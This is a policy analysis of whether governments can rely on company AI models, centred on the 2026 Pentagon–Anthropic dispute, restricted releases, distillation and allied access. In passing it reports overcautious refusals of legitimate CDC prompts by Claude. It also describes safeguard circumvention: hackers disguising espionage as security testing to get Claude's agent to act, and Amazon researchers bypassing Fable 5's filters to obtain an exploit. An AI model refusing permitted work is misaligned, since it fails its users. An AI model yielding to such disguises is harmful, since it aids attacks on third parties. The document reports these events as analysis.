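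## When can a government rely on a company's AI?

In his 1966 paper, Marshall warned against simply adding up the forces of an alliance. Allies train and support their forces differently, and those forces don't work together as smoothly as one country's would. Allies are also likely to want different things in different contingencies. To compare NATO with the Warsaw Pact, an assessor would have to predict how each alliance would behave, and Marshall thought that was far beyond anyone's ability.

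An assessor who counts every American company's AI models as part of American military strength assumes that each company would supply them for any purpose in any war. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to supply its models without limits on their use, and the Pentagon spent most of the next seven months moving its classified work to other companies' models.

### How far is a company like an ally?

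An ally can decline to take part in a war. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory, although Turkey stayed in NATO. A company can refuse too, but Anthropic's limits applied to particular uses of its model, whatever the war. An assessor studying a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would therefore have to ask whether a company would allow each task. It might let its model plan supply routes and look for flaws in Chinese software, but not direct armed drones without human control.

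Allies usually have a treaty and often fear the same enemy. A company may have neither reason to help, and it has shareholders, foreign customers and staff who can resign. But a government has much more legal power over a company on its own territory than over another state. Unlike an ally whose ports the government needs, a company can also be replaced within months if competitors have similar models.

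Assured access is a government's ability to use a company's model for the purpose it needs, when it needs it. This depends on the contract and the company's usage policy, which set out what the government may do. It also depends on who hosts the model, because the host may be able to stop it from working. The company's staff must be willing to support the model and build the next one. If the company refuses, the government needs legal powers to compel it. In wartime, the computers that run the model also have to survive.

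### The break between the Pentagon and Anthropic

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public record of the 2026 dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these terms at the time and gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting.

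In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, from December until early March. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

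Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence, to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. This contradicted the first threat, because it treated Claude as essential to national defence rather than too dangerous to use.

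Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The air campaign against Iran began the following day, and American forces used Claude in it.

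The formal designation followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei more draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

### Why neither side gave way

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also objected that the company wanted to restrict the Pentagon beyond what the law required and to have a role in approving operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

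Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during an operation. The record doesn't show what the executive was worried about. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the Pentagon's case without relying on claims of sabotage. He wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, and had supported the government in court. He argued that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of a product that missions depend on. This concern is reasonable because a commander under attack cannot stop to interpret a usage policy or call a company for permission.

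Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. The company also said that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose.

If Amodei was right about reliability, the ban on autonomous warfare did little to weaken American forces in 2026, because they could not have depended on Claude for it anyway. The ban could matter more as models improve, since a drone that loses its radio link may have to act alone. Mass surveillance of Americans has little effect on the military balance with a foreign state. Losing Claude for the two prohibited uses therefore probably weakened the United States less than losing it for everything else.

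### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so the case went to two courts. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in the California case. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the label under the other law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

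In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had not given it a fair chance to respond, and had misused a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so the ruling did not give Anthropic any right to military business.

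On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a case about a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Two of the three judges held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, summarise the majority's view that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility.

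Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling would give the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. For now, the label remains in force under the 2018 law.

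If the ruling survives, it could increase or reduce the government's access to AI. Companies that already depend on government work may become less willing to refuse particular uses of their AI, while others may decide that military contracts are too risky to take. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reports that seventeen former officials told the court the decision would "threaten all defense contractors". It is too early to tell which effect will be larger.

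### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Its published terms allowed "all lawful purposes" but referred to existing laws and policies on surveillance and human control of weapons. OpenAI also said it would run its own safety systems and keep cleared staff involved. In a message to Anthropic's employees, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so the other vendors the Pentagon authorised in May presumably accepted some version of the same language.

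Having several suppliers made Anthropic easier to replace, but replacing it still took months. In March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic tools in use against Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved by 10 September, and that the work in the Maven targeting platform had moved months earlier. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude, as Vincent reported.

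In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir makes Maven, so it had good reason to reassure its customer. Changing models creates problems that may not interrupt operations, because every model makes characteristic mistakes that operators take months to learn, as Scientific American pointed out. Still, Claude kept working until its replacements were ready, which made the change much less dangerous than a sudden withdrawal during a war would have been.

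Michael admitted that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because its maker could have fallen behind its competitors. If two suppliers each have a one-in-five chance of withdrawing from a given war and decide independently, the chance of losing both is one in twenty-five. The chance is higher if both object to the same use or depend on the same cloud provider, so an assessor should not assume that eight vendors are independent of one another.

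The label also didn't end Anthropic's contribution to American security. In April, Anthropic gave selected government agencies access to its cyber model Mythos, and news reports cited in Lin's order said that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. By June, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* in The Cairo Review, an Egyptian policy journal. An assessor who counted Anthropic as unavailable after March would have missed one of the company's most militarily useful models.

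### Who could switch the model off?

The evidence in the District Court strongly contradicted Michael's fear that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Once Anthropic had handed the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not view the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself, and replacing it means training a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The usage policy was only a contractual promise, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The government submitted nothing to rebut this evidence.

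The Pentagon's access to the Claude models it already had was therefore fairly secure, at least from interference by Anthropic, but it could not count on getting later ones because it needed the company to keep supplying them.

A model can also refuse a task because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. A military can test for such refusals, but it may not think of every request it will need to make in a war.

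SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, is an earlier case in which the owner had much more direct control. Elon Musk activated it over Ukraine within hours of a Ukrainian minister's request in February 2022, and Ukrainian troops came to depend on it to communicate and operate drones. That September, Ukraine asked him to extend coverage to Crimea so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet. He refused, and later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war".

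Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) first said that Musk had cut off existing Starlink coverage near Crimea. Isaacson later corrected this, because the coverage there had not been active. In February 2023, however, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones. Ukraine had thousands of terminals by then, but they could not work without satellites that SpaceX controlled.

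If a company runs the computers that host its AI model, it can refuse a request or stop the service immediately, as Starlink's operator can. Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems was closer to a weapon that had already been delivered. OpenAI's agreement permits a wider range of uses, but it provides the model only through the cloud and leaves OpenAI in charge of its safety systems. Anthropic therefore had less power than OpenAI to interrupt what it had already supplied, although an assessor who read only the usage terms would consider OpenAI the more dependable supplier.

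In mid-2026 the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, its most capable public model. According to The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business had reportedly warned officials of a way around the model's safeguards. So an AI company and a government can agree on terms and still depend on the cloud provider that hosts the model, which has its own view of the risks.

### What can a government compel?

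The US government has several ways to influence an AI company that will not cooperate. Most work better for obtaining existing products than new ones.

| Tool | What it could compel | What it could not compel |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | Supply, support and uses that the company has agreed to | Terms that the company will not sign |
| Reporting rules | Information about models, tests and computers | Military use of a model |
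| Exclusion from government business | Removal of the company's products by agencies and their contractors | Supply of the product |
| Priority order | Faster supply of models or computing time already on sale | Probably not a new model made to order |
| Restriction on release | Withholding a model from some or all customers | Supply to the armed forces |
| Nationalisation | Control of the weights, computers, buildings and records | Continued work by researchers |

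A purchase contract gives a government the least assurance when it most needs the AI, because the company can refuse to renew the contract or to add a new use. Officials can reduce this risk by, for example, requiring the supplier to leave a working copy of the model in place for a fixed period. Threatening to exclude the company from government work may pressure it into agreeing, but if the threat fails, the government loses the product.

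Reporting rules let the government learn about a company's AI but don't let it use that AI. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on powerful models, including the results of safety tests. A 2026 order from President Trump instead offered a voluntary process in which companies give the government access to models for 30 days before release.

The same act lets the government issue priority orders, which require a company to accept a defence contract and fill it before other customers' orders. These work well for steel or ammunition, and they could probably give the Pentagon first access to a hosted model or a cloud company's computers. That would be valuable in a war if demand exceeded the available hardware.

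Whether a priority order could have removed Anthropic's two limits is much less clear. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject such an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have answered that the phrase covers ordinary commercial matters such as price and payment, and does not let a company veto military uses. Hegseth never issued a priority order, so no court had to choose between these readings.

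The regulations also let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or for something it has made only for its own use and hasn't recently sold. A version of Claude retrained to carry out autonomous attacks might fall under the first exception, and a model used only inside the company might fall under the second. The department that issued these rules could change them, and a court might defer to the president in an emergency. But an assessor should not assume that the government could obtain a company's best unreleased model just by ordering it.

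Nationalisation would solve the problem of ownership, but it would be slow and contentious. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Even if Congress authorised a takeover, the government would have to pay the owners. The Cairo Review adds that a takeover would raise hard questions about liability, intellectual property and competition law. It says leading AI companies are more likely to remain private but work under closer government supervision, somewhat like defence contractors, with security clearances and government priority in a crisis.

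That arrangement would probably give the government better access than ownership would, because it is less likely to drive away the people who build the models.

### The people who build the next model

The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans involuntary servitude, so researchers at a nationalised company could resign. Those who stayed could choose to do no more than their managers asked. A government that took over a railway could keep running the trains with the existing tracks and engines, but one that took over an AI company would get a model that competitors might surpass within months. The Chinese government has more legal power over its companies, but it too could lose their best researchers by taking them over.

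Staff can also limit what a willing company supplies. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System, and Google chose not to renew the contract. The programme continued with other suppliers. In the Anthropic case, the D.C. Circuit records that employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic even though their employers were selling AI to the Pentagon. A government therefore cannot judge from an executive's signature alone what a company would do in an unpopular war.

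This dependence on staff may weaken as AI does more of the research. A government that seized an internal model could use it to help develop a successor, even if many of the researchers had left. It would still need people who could choose good experiments and recognise mistakes. Nobody has tested how few would be enough, and the value of nationalisation depends heavily on that number.

### Data centres under attack

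A government with permission to use a model can still lose access to it if an enemy destroys the computers that run it. Iran attacked commercial data centres early in the 2026 war. Amazon's cloud business said that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. It reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Later in March, Tasnim, an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, published a list of American technology companies' sites in the region as possible targets.

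It is unclear whether the damage interrupted any American military work. The United States can run models in data centres at home, far beyond the range of Iranian drones, but China or Russia could threaten those sites with long-range missiles, sabotage or cyberattacks. Forces near the front also need a working connection to a distant data centre, and an enemy can jam or cut that connection without attacking the data centre itself.

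Cloud companies usually divide a region's computers among several sites so that customers can keep working when one fails. This protects well against fires and equipment faults, which rarely affect several sites at once, but less well against an enemy who can attack them all on the same night. The owner may also close an undamaged site to protect its staff.

Running smaller models on computers that troops carry would reduce dependence on distant sites, but those models would be less capable. For the largest models, the Pentagon could keep copies of the weights in several locations. Each location would still need enough spare chips and electricity to take over the work.

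## How do release, copying and theft change who holds a capability?

Keeping copies of a model's weights in several places helps a government survive an attack, but it also gives a thief more places to steal them from. China can also gain an American capability without theft. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude's coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations, and linked them with high confidence to the Chinese state. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the hackers passed the work off as defensive security testing and left 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to the model. A few intrusions succeeded.

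The table lists the main routes by which a capability spreads. The times are rough and assume that the rival already has good engineers.

| Route | What the rival gets | How soon | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | The whole model, permanently | Within days | Hardware to run it |
| Paid access | Use of the model until the company stops it | The same day | Fees and false accounts |
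| Distillation | Selected skills, added to a model of its own | Weeks to months | Queries, a base model and some training |
| Theft of weights | The whole model, perhaps secretly | Once it has the hardware ready | An espionage operation and hardware |
| Published research | A method | Months to years | Experiments and a full training run |
| Movement of staff | Knowledge that nobody wrote down | Months to years | Salaries, experiments and training |

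How long a lead lasts depends on a rival's fastest way to catch up. Suppose Chinese developers would need nine months to match an American model on their own but could distil its most useful skill in four. The American lead in that skill is then four months, and a successful theft would end it at once.

### What the rival actually gets

Paid access to frontier models is cheap. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that a full attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about £65, and the best public models of early 2026 got more than halfway through. But the developer can monitor its customers and cut them off, so a foreign military couldn't depend on paid access in a war. Some hackers who used Claude also had to check its work by hand because it sometimes invented results.

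An open-weight model is much more dependable, provided the user has the hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes when stored at one byte each. Just holding them in memory would take 35 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Most armies could afford that many chips, but far fewer could afford enough to run thousands of copies.

Stolen weights are as useful as published ones, and the victim may not know that a rival has them. A file the size of K3's would cross a gigabit connection in a little over six hours, so moving the weights isn't the hard part. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. Thefts by governments are harder to count because the thief wants to stay hidden and the victim may prefer to keep quiet. An assessor should therefore treat a company's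 sole possession of a model as probable rather than certain. Even so, a rival does not learn from stolen weights how to build the next model, so the victim may regain its lead within months.

Published research helps a rival build its own models. The transformer design behind today's language models and PyTorch, a popular software framework for training them, were open to everyone from the start, according to CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*. Governments have had little success stopping this kind of spread. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a kind of weapon and limited its sale abroad. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had largely dropped the controls.

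Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. This drop is reasonable evidence that the United States is gaining less of this knowledge from abroad, but it doesn't show that China is gaining more.

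### The restricted release of Mythos

A company can slow the spread of a capability by limiting who may use the model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview because it feared the model would make large cyberattacks more likely. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to roughly 40 other organisations responsible for critical software (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said it wanted to give defenders a head start. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic held talks with the government at the launch while fighting it in two legal disputes.

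On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations to the project after several weeks of work with the government and others. CyberScoop reported that the new partners were in 15 countries.

About a week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), it has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but with safeguards that block potentially harmful cyber work. Those safeguards were therefore the main barrier between ordinary customers and Mythos's abilities. Anyone who stole the weights could probably avoid the safeguards that run outside the model.

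Researchers at Amazon then got around the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write an exploit. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. It objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

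The government was now deciding who could have the models. On 26 June it cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new filter, which Anthropic said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Mythos 5 stayed restricted, and Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other American and foreign partners. Officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

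The best public evidence on how long the advantage lasted comes from the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, published on 23 July. K3 did not reach the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The leading American models did so in twenty tasks on average. K3 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. The American models were not named, so it is unclear whether Mythos was among them. The testers switched off the models' outer safeguards, which was appropriate for measuring what a government with full access could do.

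American companies kept a clear lead over published Chinese models for at least three and a half months after Mythos Preview appeared. By September, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, so the lead was probably much smaller, at least for easier targets. Nobody outside China knows whether a company there had a better internal model earlier.

A few months can be valuable if defenders use them to repair the flaws that Glasswing's partners found. Those repairs will still hold after a rival gets an equivalent model, which it could use to target any flaws that remain. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them, so an assessor should count repairs rather than discoveries. The restriction may also have helped American offence, given the NSA's reported use of Mythos against Chinese networks.

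### How distillation works

In distillation, developers collect a strong model's answers and train a weaker model to imitate them. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. In 2024, they used these examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the case, which comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be reused many times.

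Cost comparisons can make distillation look cheaper than it is. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) compares the $600 that Stanford researchers spent on a distilled model in 2023 with the $82,000 cost of training Meta's Llama. But the Stanford team started from Llama, so Meta had already paid the $82,000. A Chinese company likewise needs a good base model, either its own or someone else's open-weight one, before answers from American models are much use to it.

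Distillation also passes on only what appears in the stronger model's answers. If Fable 5 refuses to write exploits, its answers contain few to learn from, although its ordinary programming answers could still help the model trained on them become better at hacking.

### The accusations against Chinese companies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to make millions of requests to Claude. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, later warned in a memo that the interfaces that companies sell to customers were an "unprotected pipeline" for American intellectual property.

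In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, made a much broader accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

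According to the agencies, the companies got around regional bans through resellers called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and switched automatically to another supplier when one blocked them. The agencies advised American companies to look for these patterns, share what they learned and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could spoil a rival's training data, but an honest customer wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers without knowing why.

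Some of the dates in the advisory conflict. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek could have used the two models for later versions of V3, but not in the period given.

The agencies also wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was public for a few days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot introduced K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, the data could have influenced only the last stages of training, so it probably accounts for only a small part of what K3 can do. But if the agencies are right, a rival can start training on a new American model's answers within weeks of its release.

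China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It said distillation was a normal technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The foreign ministry also dismissed the advisory, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). Chinese officials had been a little more flexible in private talks in Chengdu in July, where they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments, according to a US official quoted by Reuters.

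### How much of the catch-up does it explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Elbaum concludes that distillation very likely accounts for a significant part of the catch-up, though he admits that its contribution would be difficult to measure. He argues that China, with about 15 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity against roughly three-quarters for the United States, has too little to discover frontier capabilities by trial and error.

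Elbaum wrote in June, before Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders believed. If frontier models need less computing power, China's shortage of chips is a weaker reason to think its companies must be copying. The shortage still limits how many experiments they can run, so distillation could save them a lot of work without being the main source of their progress. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without answers from American models and compare the results, but only the Chinese companies have the data to do this for their own models.

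The cause of the catch-up matters for forecasts, though it doesn't change what Chinese forces could use today. If Chinese progress depends mostly on the outputs of American models, better detection of distillation and longer restricted releases could widen the gap again, and a Chinese lead would be unlikely. Those measures would achieve little if the progress depends mostly on Chinese engineering. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

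Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon pay companies to delay the public release of important models, so that American forces can start using them before rivals can distil them. Companies can already offer the government 30 days of early access, which is useful for finding and repairing software flaws, but American forces have needed a year or more to put a first model into a new setting. A delay that long would cost the company at least a year of sales, and competitors might surpass the model before its public release.

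### Controls on models, and what they mean for allies

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and announced further limits in November 2026. Its controls on models are much less settled. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before its main requirements took effect. Anthropic says most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold, so the rule would not have covered them.

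The Commerce Department based its June 2026 order on a 2018 export law that is still in force. Legal commentators described the order as the first use of export controls to stop access to a running model rather than shipments of chips or transfers of weights. The department published no criteria for the decision. After it lifted the controls, access depended mainly on the companies' own terms, the voluntary review before release, and whether officials chose to send another letter. Other leading developers have reportedly agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

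Allies have little protection against losing access to a model. In June, an order cut off businesses and government users in allied countries from Fable 5 without warning, and usually without any right to compensation. The reason was a flaw in the model's safeguards, not anything the allies had done. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight.

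Anyone assessing an alliance therefore has to ask which American models each ally could still use in a given crisis. In a war over Taiwan, Washington would have good reason to keep Japan supplied, but a hurried order about a security problem could cut off Japanese defenders when they needed the models. Clearing even a first group of trusted American organisations took two weeks in June, so the United States could reduce this risk by agreeing exemptions in advance.

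Few allies could build a replacement, because the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to satellite navigation. America's ability to deny GPS in a crisis encouraged Europe to build its own system, Galileo, even though they had been allies for decades. For AI they recommend cheaper protections, including negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional projects, and open-weight models that countries run on their own computers.

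### The military case for open weights

Open-weight models could also protect American forces from their own suppliers, an argument CSIS made before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. If the Pentagon holds the weights, it can run the model on its own secure computers and have several contractors compete to adapt and maintain the system. Outside researchers can also look for faults. CSIS compares this to military hardware. In its nearly $70 billion programme for a new assault aircraft, the Army rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because the bidder did not fully meet its requirements on technical data.

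The main objection is that China's army can download the same model. How much this helps China depends on what it already has:

gain to the rival = usefulness of the released model − usefulness of the best model the rival can already use

China would gain very little if an American company released a model slightly weaker than Kimi K3, but it would probably have gained a great deal if the weights of Mythos 5 had been published. Likewise, the Chinese release of K3 adds little for an American agency with access to better closed models, but much more for a country that has no frontier developer and fears losing access to American models.

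Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, which makes such models awkward insurance for American allies. Beijing cannot take back copies the allies already have, but it could stop Chinese companies from releasing new models. Allies would also have to trust that a Chinese model had no hidden behaviour, which is difficult to rule out by testing. American open-weight models would reduce both worries, though allies would still depend on American companies to keep releasing them.

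If both sides run the same weights, one may still get more use out of them. The United States has a far larger supply of advanced chips than China and could run more copies, but the advantage in a particular battle might go to whichever army had already connected the model to its own data.

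## How do commercial incentives shape what a state can draw on?

An army that holds a model's weights can keep running that model for years. It gets a better model only if some company finds one worth building, and companies choose their projects mostly by what customers and investors will pay for. Expected revenue therefore affects which capabilities exist, how much computing capacity supports them, and whether the companies that make them stay in business long enough to improve them.

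### Four markets for AI

In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a CNAS discussion paper, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) examine how different ways of earning money from AI would affect American security. They list three security interests: limiting misuse while allowing beneficial uses, keeping AI systems reliable and controllable, and staying ahead of rivals such as China. They then compare four markets.

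| Market | What it rewards | Effect on security interests |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | Higher productivity, reliability | Mostly helpful, because firms face legal and reputational risks and want secure models, though their caution slows adoption |
| Consumers | Many users who spend a lot of time with the product | Mostly unhelpful, because users rarely notice or pay for protection against wider risks |
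| Governments | Reliability in dangerous work | Helpful when officials set high standards, harmful when they press companies to remove safeguards |
| Internal use | An advantage for the company itself | Mixed, because few people can misuse the model but outsiders cannot check it |

Businesses currently use AI mostly for software engineering and back-office work. Writing and repairing software takes similar skills to finding flaws in it, so sales of coding tools have helped pay for a capability that intelligence agencies want. Other military needs have few civilian customers. Hardly any business needs a model that can run on a drone after an enemy has jammed its radio link, for example, so a government that wants one will probably have to pay for it.

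Internal use could become the most important of the four for an assessor. A company whose model was good at picking stocks might use it to trade rather than sell access to it. DeepSeek began as a side project of a trading firm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share listing as a plan to have AI do the research that produces better AI. He writes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Such research uses computers that could otherwise serve paying customers, and it could produce a country's strongest models where the government has the least visibility.

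Leading models also lose their commercial value quickly, because competitors and free open-weight models catch up within months. Gertz and Kilcrease consider a future in which "good enough" models offer about 80 per cent of the best performance for 10 per cent of the price and take most of the market. Companies would then have less reason to pay for the next advance. That would matter most for military tasks that only the best model can perform.

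Commercial reasons also determine where the computers go, and a defence planner might choose different sites. Builders look for cheap energy, quick permits and good undersea cables, which has helped to draw data centres to the Gulf, within range of Iranian drones.

Gertz and Kilcrease base their analysis on published research and dozens of interviews, and don't claim to show that one market structure is better for security than another. Their account of the incentives is plausible, but nobody has yet measured how strongly each market changes what companies build.

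### How much does a small customer count?

In March 2026, Anthropic's head of public sector business told a court that the company expected to lose more than $150 million a year in existing and expected Defense Department contracts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. That was about 0.8 per cent of the company's annualised revenue, which Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported as just over $19 billion. All public sector work, which the company expected to bring in more than $500 million a year, was about 2.6 per cent.

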